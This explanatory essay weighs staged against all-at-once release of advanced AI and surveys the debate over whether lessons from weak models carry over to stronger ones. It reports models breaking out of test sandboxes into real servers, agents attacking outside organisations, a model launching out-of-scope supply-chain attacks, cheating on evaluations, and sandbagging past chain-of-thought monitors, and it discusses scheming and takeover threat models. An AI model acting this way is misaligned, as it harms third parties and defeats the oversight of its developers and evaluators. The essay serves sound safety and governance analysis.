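# Staged or all at once: sequencing the testing, release and risk mitigation of advanced AI

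## What does it mean to address AI risks in stages?

A developer can release an advanced AI system all at once or in stages. In an all-at-once release, the developer makes the system broadly available in one step, as soon as it has finished its own testing. In a staged release, the developer opens the system to successively wider groups, and decides before each widening whether the evidence supports it. A stage is a period in which only a stated group may use the system, for stated purposes and under stated safeguards. A gate is the decision that lets a system pass to the next stage, together with the evidence that the decision requires.

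"Stages" can also refer to the order in which risks are addressed. Advanced AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, act against the wishes of the people running it, or leave a small group with power that nobody else can check. In sequential mitigation, a government or company addresses these risks one at a time, in a chosen order. In joint mitigation, it works on all of them in parallel and does not advance until each is acceptably under control.

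The two kinds of staging are separate choices, and a person can want one without the other. They are easy to confuse because both sound cautious.

### The risks, and what counts as a safeguard

Misuse is the easiest of the risks to picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls it malicious use and defines it as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. The person is at fault, and the AI system may be working exactly as its designers intended.

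Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Boaz Barak (2026), who works at OpenAI and Harvard, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that today's models mostly fail in ways still related to the task. For example, a model may follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, or break a constraint any user would have taken for granted in order to finish the task. A far worse failure is scheming, in which a model pretends to do the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. Barak thinks current models do not scheme, but he does not rule out that more capable ones will.

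Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain economic or political power that others can no longer check. Barak describes two routes to it, neither of which requires the AI to malfunction. Inequality could become so extreme that the owners of most resources also hold most of the political power, or bad actors could use AI to turn a democracy into an authoritarian state.

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Some are built into the model, such as a trained refusal to answer questions about nerve agents. Others operate outside it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, software that monitors for suspicious use, and the ability to close accounts. Someone who downloads a model gets only the built-in safeguards and can often remove them.

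### How the two choices come apart

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing models in stages but addressing their risks together. The paper comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Under the framework, a developer would sort each model into a green, yellow or red zone before publishing it. A green model can be released in full. A yellow model gets a narrower release, such as access for vetted researchers, or use through the developer's own servers while the developer evaluates the case for going further. Release of a red model stops. This is joint mitigation because a model is red if it crosses a red line in any one domain, and the domains include cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model that is too good at hacking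 is therefore red even if it is harmless in biology.

Sequential mitigation does not require restricted access to models. For example, the online essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that deliberate harm becomes a problem earlier than misalignment does, since even an image generator or a program that predicts protein structures can do damage if misused. It concludes that society will have to solve misuse first to have a good chance of reaching the alignment problem at all, and that alignment will then be much easier to solve. Someone who accepts this order could still want every model released to everyone on launch day, and put the early effort into outside defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

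Barak leans against staging either the release of models or the mitigation of risks. He defends iterative deployment, which means releasing each new model widely and using what people learn from it to make the next one safer, although he accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He also wants to consider all the risks together, because a measure against one can worsen another. Fear of misuse, for example, pushes governments to restrict access, even though the risk of concentrated power is a reason to widen it.

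*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes two ways in which better alignment can do harm. The first is a "bad principal problem": if the person whom an AI system obeys wants to do harm, better alignment helps that person do it. The second is a "dangerous valley", in which added alignment makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for the deployment to be good for society. Another essay, *Alignment is not all you need*, argues that some problems would remain even if misalignment were perfectly solved, including the pressure on every developer to deploy first. These points count against addressing risks in a strict order. They don't rule out staging, since one problem may arrive years before another and nobody has unlimited staff.

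### The ladder of stages

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) builds on that work and rejects as a false dichotomy the choice between open and closed models that often frames public debate. For the most capable systems, it helps to start the sequence earlier, before anyone outside the company has access. The stages are then training, internal deployment, testing by outside evaluators, access for approved partners, general access with safeguards, and release of the weights. Many models skip some of these stages.

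The most important feature of each stage is how much the developer can still undo. The developer may be able to withdraw access to the system, but the effects of that access are mostly irreversible at every stage.

During training, the model exists only on the developer's machines, as a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer can stop the run, change the data, start over or delete the result. Choices made during training also have lasting effects. Tse and colleagues point out that users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, so they count filtering hazardous material out of training data among the most durable protections available. This protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the finished model the dangerous documents and ask for help with them.

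Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future AI systems will all be deployed this way first. The developer can end this stage with one management decision, without recalling a product. But the code the model wrote and the research it did remain, and some of that work goes into its successors. Outsiders also see very little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator, the FDA, before and during testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how AI companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release.

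Keeping a model internal does not guarantee that its effects stay inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can switch such a model off, but that does not undo the break-in.

Next, the developer gives access to outside evaluators, the auditors and red-teamers who look for ways to make the system misbehave before someone malicious does. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives this early access as the standard example of staged release, in which each stage leaves time for experts to examine the system and for the developer to add fixes. At this point the developer can still withdraw the evaluators' access, retrain the model, or cancel the release.

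Approved partners are organisations that use the model for real work, such as a security firm looking for flaws in widely used software. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would keep the most capable systems at this stage, with verified identities, a record of use and the power to revoke access. Revoking access is possible at this stage but not fully effective. Solaiman observes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords. Even after losing access, a partner that had a six-month start on its competitors keeps whatever it gained.

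Most people encounter AI through general access with safeguards, using either a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can still monitor usage, limit its rate, spot odd patterns, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These controls explain why a developer can open a system to millions of users and still count the step as reversible. But the developer can't take back the answers people have already received, and some users may have trained other models on them.

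The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download. This lets a hospital run the model without sending patient records to another company, and lets speakers of languages that the big developers neglect adapt it themselves. Some safety research also needs direct access to the parameters. But every item on Toh and Jain's list is lost for each downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the model are also weak. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

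The final stage of release, publishing a model's weights, is irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to an API, and finally to open weights in 2026. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began by offering the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

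Releasing a model "all at once" can mean giving everyone access to a hosted chatbot or publishing the model's weights. A developer that opens a hosted chatbot to everyone on the same day skips several stages of release but can still restrict or withdraw access later, whereas it can't recall weights once it has published them. Much of the disagreement about staged release is about whether to publish weights, and arguments against doing so don't necessarily apply to broad hosted access.

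*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release decisions need concrete, testable safety criteria, not just a statement of principles. Tse and colleagues would apply a stricter test before a model's weights are released openly. They would judge the model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after modifying it, and they would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. Both conditions are stricter because nobody can correct a mistake after the weights are released.

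### What a restricted stage buys, and what it costs

A restricted stage is a period when only the developer, governments or approved partners can use a model. It provides information about how the system behaves and gives other people time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months, and used the gaps to do research on its own and with outside partners. Solaiman says the time between stages is for this kind of work, and estimates that a substantial study of a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

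Delaying a risk helps only if people use the extra time to prepare for it. Barak makes this point about proposals to pause AI development. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have been slow to act on climate change for decades, and it is not obvious which pattern their response to AI will follow. He similarly sees restrictions on what models will say about biological weapons as a way to gain time for stronger defences, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccines.

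Restricting a model's release also delays its benefits for everyone outside the approved group, including people who would have used it for protection. Barak gives the example of hospitals and city halls that cannot afford full-time security staff and could have an AI agent install their software patches. A developer can reverse the restriction by opening the model later, but cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

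Meanwhile, those who get access first have something that others lack. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of AI seriously but still worries that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies will end up deciding who can work at the frontier. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* likewise rejects both a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people and one in which individuals lack broad access to the tools they depend on.

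Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, notes that people who share the same goals, including democratic accountability and avoiding catastrophe, reach very different conclusions about restricted access. Much of the difference seems to come from assumptions they do not always state. Someone who expects a few companies to keep most of the money from advanced AI will see a long restricted stage as a head start for those companies, while someone who expects the gains to spread through cheaper goods or public spending will mind it less. Expectations about access matter too, because a restricted stage that lasts three months and includes universities looks very different from a permanent one that gives access only to the military and the developer.

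The remaining assumption is about oversight. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules that country. A restricted stage that a regulator oversees and can end differs from one that a company runs on its own authority, even when the approved users are the same.

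## Can society learn step by step, or must the first attempt succeed?

Any staged plan assumes that people can use what they learn at one stage in the next. That assumption has two parts. The recovery premise is that when a system fails, people survive the failure, notice it and can correct it before they move on. The carry-over premise is that what they learn from one system still applies to the next, stronger one. If both hold, a developer can make its mistakes early, while they do little harm, and reach powerful systems with most of the faults already fixed.

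Society mostly learns to use ordinary technology step by step. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital can switch off a tool like that, and the next developer knows to check for the same mistake.

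OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. The company used to imagine AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI did arrive in a single moment, the company reasons, people could only prepare by practising on weak systems, treating them with more caution than their power seems to justify. With a series of systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

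The theory behind iterative deployment is that wide use shows the developer how people actually misuse a model and gives society time to adjust while the models are still fairly weak.

OpenAI cites its decision to initially hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of its older thinking. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who was there for the release, disagrees, arguing that the gradual release was already iterative deployment because OpenAI shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a developer can learn from use without releasing the model to everyone at once, though it will learn from fewer users.

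OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future systems. It says it may one day limit a model to trusted users, or release only the tools a model has made.

### The step that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think society can't learn step by step when it most needs to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, so researchers can test them and survive the failures. In the second, called After, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), or several of them together, could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers have to do the alignment work Before, but it has to hold After, when nobody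 can test it because a failed test would leave no one alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even tests run as close to the line as possible may not show how an AI will behave beyond it, because the AI's situation changes at the line. They imagine making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well throughout the trial because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

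Researchers could also trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to. But this only works on AIs weak enough to fall for the trick, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about stronger ones. They also think that reading the AI's internal states wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers would need a theory of how those states change as the AI becomes more capable, and they could not have tested that theory on an AI that really could take over.

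Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives historical cases in which serious people had experience and time to prepare, and still failed in a way they could not undo. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which was built to receive software updates by radio so that engineers could repair it on Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No further update could reach the lander, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

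NASA lost its Mars Observer probe after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown other probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space.

Yudkowsky's remaining case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to slow them long enough for France to move its own troops into place. The invasion was gradual in that one unit followed another, but France could not rebuild its defences between one unit and the next.

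Viking is relevant to whether mistakes can be fixed, the Mars Observer to whether earlier experience carries over, and the Maginot Line to the hope that a gradual process will leave time to adapt. The cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. One reader of the essay pointed out that Germany also had only one try at its invasion and succeeded.

### What the two sides actually dispute

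Yudkowsky and Soares can accept both premises for weak systems. But they say that with the first system able to overpower humanity, recovery becomes impossible and the earlier lessons won't carry over well enough. Their pessimism needs both claims, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Having only one try is much less frightening if you can learn enough beforehand. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making an irreversible bet that it contains no deadly poison, but the bet is safe enough to be reasonable. People also got the moon landing right on the first try, because they had learned enough in similar conditions with lower stakes.

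People have long argued over whether Yudkowsky denies that step-by-step learning is possible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused him of shifting between two claims: that alignment must work on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky rejects the second claim. He argues that previous missions helped the Mars Observer get as far as it did, but not enough for it to succeed.

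So the disagreement is about how much the lessons would carry over in the case of AI. One commenter complained that the essay contains nothing that could determine this, and that seems right. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in fast progress, makes the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Their central claim is indeed about conditions that nobody has observed, but so is the claim that the lessons will carry over, and it is just as hard to prove.

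Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a system that can overpower humanity. He calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage, and it comes in several forms. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to do it by coordinating. Humans might also lose control because too many AIs sought power independently, over a short or long period.

Carlsmith thinks we should try to prevent any single AI from reaching that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. It is harder to prevent a group of AIs from reaching it together, because restraining one powerful AI may require other powerful AIs, and they might join it. Separate attempts spread over a long period are easier to handle. If six months pass between one AI's escape and the next, people have time to regain control, so the recovery premise is more likely to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares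 reply that a scheme in which AIs police one another must itself work the first time.

If the first attempt succeeds, developers might then build a stronger system and face the same problem again. Suppose each of n such steps has an independent chance p of irreversible failure. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^n, which is about 37% for 100 steps at 1% risk each. To keep the long-run chance of survival above zero, developers would have to reduce the risk at each new step quickly enough that all the risks add up to a finite total. Dividing the same progress into more steps therefore helps only if the smaller steps are safe enough to lower the combined risk.

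### Why progress might be gradual

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that any one system will suddenly leap ahead of the rest. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an older essay, he argues that progress in one small area of technology often comes in large jumps, but that these average out over wider areas, and "mental tasks" is a very wide area. A breakthrough that carried one team's AI far past everyone else's would therefore be a much larger jump than we should expect from the history of innovation. He predicts that many suppliers will compete with similar systems, and expects people to deal with most problems as they appear.

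Hanson's examples support the recovery premise. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would notice and replace it. If an AI running a whole firm stopped answering to the investors, it would resemble a coup by the firm's managers, which existing institutions usually handle well enough. Hanson would rather invest money now and spend the larger sum on controlling AIs later, when people can see in detail how AIs do the work where losing control matters.

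The averaging argument doesn't rule out a catastrophe from one narrow ability, such as designing a pathogen, and Hanson himself expects sudden jumps in progress in narrow areas. He proposes liability insurance for harm to bystanders, which could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 but couldn't compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that the effects on society would still take decades, because companies have to turn methods into products and people have to change how they work. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The large gains came when factory owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults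 used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Better self-driving software allowed cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round. The process is close to a staged release, and is probably the essay's best case for learning by steps. For catastrophic risks more generally, they favour resilience, meaning that society should get better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They think that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

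Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that risks come mainly from deployment. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow down a criminal who needs only one capable model, or a developer that uses its own model internally. The argument also assumes that institutions will have time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI rapidly accelerated technological progress, there would by default be no time for slow trial and error. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Someone who disagrees with them on those points has little reason to be reassured by the history of electricity.

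*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a MIRI researcher in a personal capacity, is mostly about the word "continuous". It notes that AI forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend extrapolated from past data. Such progress is predictable, but it may be neither slow nor safe. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s.

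The same reply questions OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help align superintelligence. An AI capable enough to help might also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two thresholds are. OpenAI answers that it will gather evidence along the way. This assumes that AI will become capable enough to help before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or at least that people can recognise the dangerous threshold before they cross it.

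Barak gives a more specific reason to think that lessons carry over. As long as models fail without scheming, which he calls "bounded misalignment", a developer can use one model to monitor another without expecting the two to conspire. Developers can also track how misalignment changes from one model to the next. Barak thinks it will either grow or shrink as capability rises, since staying exactly level would be a strange coincidence.

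Whether misalignment shrinks or grows with each generation matters so much because the changes compound. If each generation has 10% less misalignment than the last, about a third remains after ten generations. If each has 10% more, misalignment grows to about 2.6 times its starting level. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink without any new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen. Developers can start measuring the trend while their systems are weak, but a sufficiently capable model might hide its misalignment, which would make the measured trend look better than the real one.

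Visible failures may come before that point. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models now have very uneven abilities, so one might overestimate itself and attempt something it can't finish. Developers also retrain and replace models often. A model that expected retraining to change its goals might act early and clumsily instead of waiting for a better chance. These possibilities make a recoverable warning more plausible, but they don't guarantee that the first serious attempt will fail.

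### What the capability data show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024. Epoch's September 2026 update gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

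This is decent evidence for continuity. Extending a straight line from GPT-5's score at 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, almost exactly what Astra scored. But Epoch also found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Someone who had used the earlier trend to plan the length of each stage would have allowed for roughly half the change that occurred.

Scores on individual benchmarks can change much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score by a frontier model was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard setup the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The same model's score can also vary greatly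 with the setup. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The smooth index and the sudden jump are compatible. Epoch's method treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of its capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises. A large improvement in capability hardly changes the score when C is far below D, but changes it a lot when C is close to D.

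The ARC-AGI-3 scores look much less abrupt if you allow for this curve. A standard way is to convert each score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The results are about −5.3 for March, −0.8 for July and +0.5 for September, a rise of roughly one unit a month in both intervals. Three scores from different models are far too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a jump from almost nothing to most of a benchmark can happen without a sudden change in the underlying ability.

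That isn't much comfort if the benchmark measures something dangerous. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks. At 90% reliability it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a failed step. Someone who tracked the model's reliability on each step would see steady improvement, but someone who counted only completed attacks would see little change at first and then a steep rise.

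An average across benchmarks can hide a sudden jump in one ability when dozens of others improve slowly. Danger also depends on defences. Even a smooth rise in hacking ability will eventually pass the level at which a particular bank can keep attackers out, and the average doesn't show where that level is.

The index also measures what models can do, not what they would choose to do. Bob is no more capable the day he gets the army than he was the day before. Smooth progress on the index therefore doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which is how an AI behaves once it has a real opportunity. A jump on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't confirm their view either, because an AI can suddenly get good at puzzles without doing anything that people can't recover from.

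A useful measure for designing stages is how much capability changes between one gate and the next. At 15 points a year, capability rises about 7.5 points during a six-month stage, nearly the difference between o1 and GPT-5. A developer that spends those six months studying one model may have to apply the lessons to a model that much stronger. It can reduce this difference by testing new models more often or by slowing their development.

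OpenAI accepts that learning from deployment has a limit. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. It also says that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. A developer would therefore need evidence that it can do so before deploying such a system, rather than finding out by deploying it.

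## What can controlled testing show before release?

Most of the evidence for a gate comes from tests. Developers and outside evaluators use four main kinds, listed from least to most realistic. Capability evaluations set a model tasks and score the results. Simulated environments let it act in a made-up world. In randomised trials, people attempt a difficult task with or without the model's help. In limited live use, a small group uses the model for real work. More realistic tests usually take more time and money, and they can also give a dangerous model more chances to do harm.

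### What a model can do

Evaluators run capability evaluations to find the most that a model can do. They often switch off the developer's safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building its hardest network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it.

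In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving them. The implications for real companies are less clear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned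 against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Evaluators learn less from a failed test than from a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed to solve Zero Energy because it lacks the ability, or because it needed more time, better tools or a person to guide it. AISI found that how capable agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) appear depends on how much computing the test allows them. It therefore treats even the Astra results as a minimum estimate of capability. Scores can also be too high, since AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

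Outside evaluators often have too little time and access to find a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send a model prompts and read its answers, without examining its internal activity or retraining it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have deeper access when a model is a large step up in capability or when a release decision depends on the results. They think developers can handle most of the added security risk with technical and legal protections.

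If a release gate requires only that evaluators found no dangerous ability, a developer can pass it by giving them too little time to find one. A better gate would also require a minimum level of effort in the search.

### When a test reaches the outside world

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

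AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to learn what the agents could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Other testers had similar problems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's evaluations. A staged plan therefore needs safeguards during testing, before any outside user has access.

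AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. These precautions make a test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would be online.

### How a model behaves in a simulation

Evaluators also need to know whether a model would use a dangerous ability without anyone asking it to. They can test this in a simulation, where the model can misbehave without hurting anyone.

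*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test that AISI ran on OpenAI's models. The researchers gave each model a very hard hacking challenge and a record of failed attempts, in a setting where internet access seemed to be on by accident. They wanted to see whether the model would attack outside software to solve the challenge, even though its instructions covered only certain parts of the simulated network. Another AI model simulated the response to each action, so the tested model could not reach any real system. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

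GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. They then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. That reduced the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. With so few runs, the remaining rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

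OpenAI's own simulation produced a more favourable result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 coding tasks. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI used tasks from its own internal work, while AISI designed its scenarios to provoke one particular failure. Neither simulation gives the rate of serious incidents in real use, but a developer that looked only at the average result would have missed the problem that AISI found.

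The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra may have identified the test as a simulation. Souly and colleagues found that it often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying they weren't. Some of its reasons were wrong, such as its claim that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake. The researchers can't tell whether Astra attacked because it believed nothing was real or only used that as an excuse. They count the attacks as failures either way, because Astra went beyond its instructions.

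Awareness of the test may have made Astra look worse than it is. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass a gate and then behave differently after release. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. If this trend continues, evaluators will have to keep making their simulations more realistic just to learn as much as they do now.

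Evaluators can look for this awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. A chain of thought that shows no sign of awareness is therefore less reassuring, although the result doesn't show that Astra would deliberately do badly on its own.

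### What people can do with a model

Whether a model helps someone do harm depends partly on the person. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A beginner might still be unable to use its answers in a laboratory. Researchers can directly measure whether AI helps people do a task by running a randomised trial, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without it. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the AI.

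*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups worked on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

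The trial was too small to establish that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

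The partial results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it.

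The trial is good evidence that exam scores don't show what a beginner can do in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed, but cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on digital biology tasks than those with only the internet. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models also often gave people wrong DNA sequences and told them to order the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, even if they can't teach someone to handle cells.

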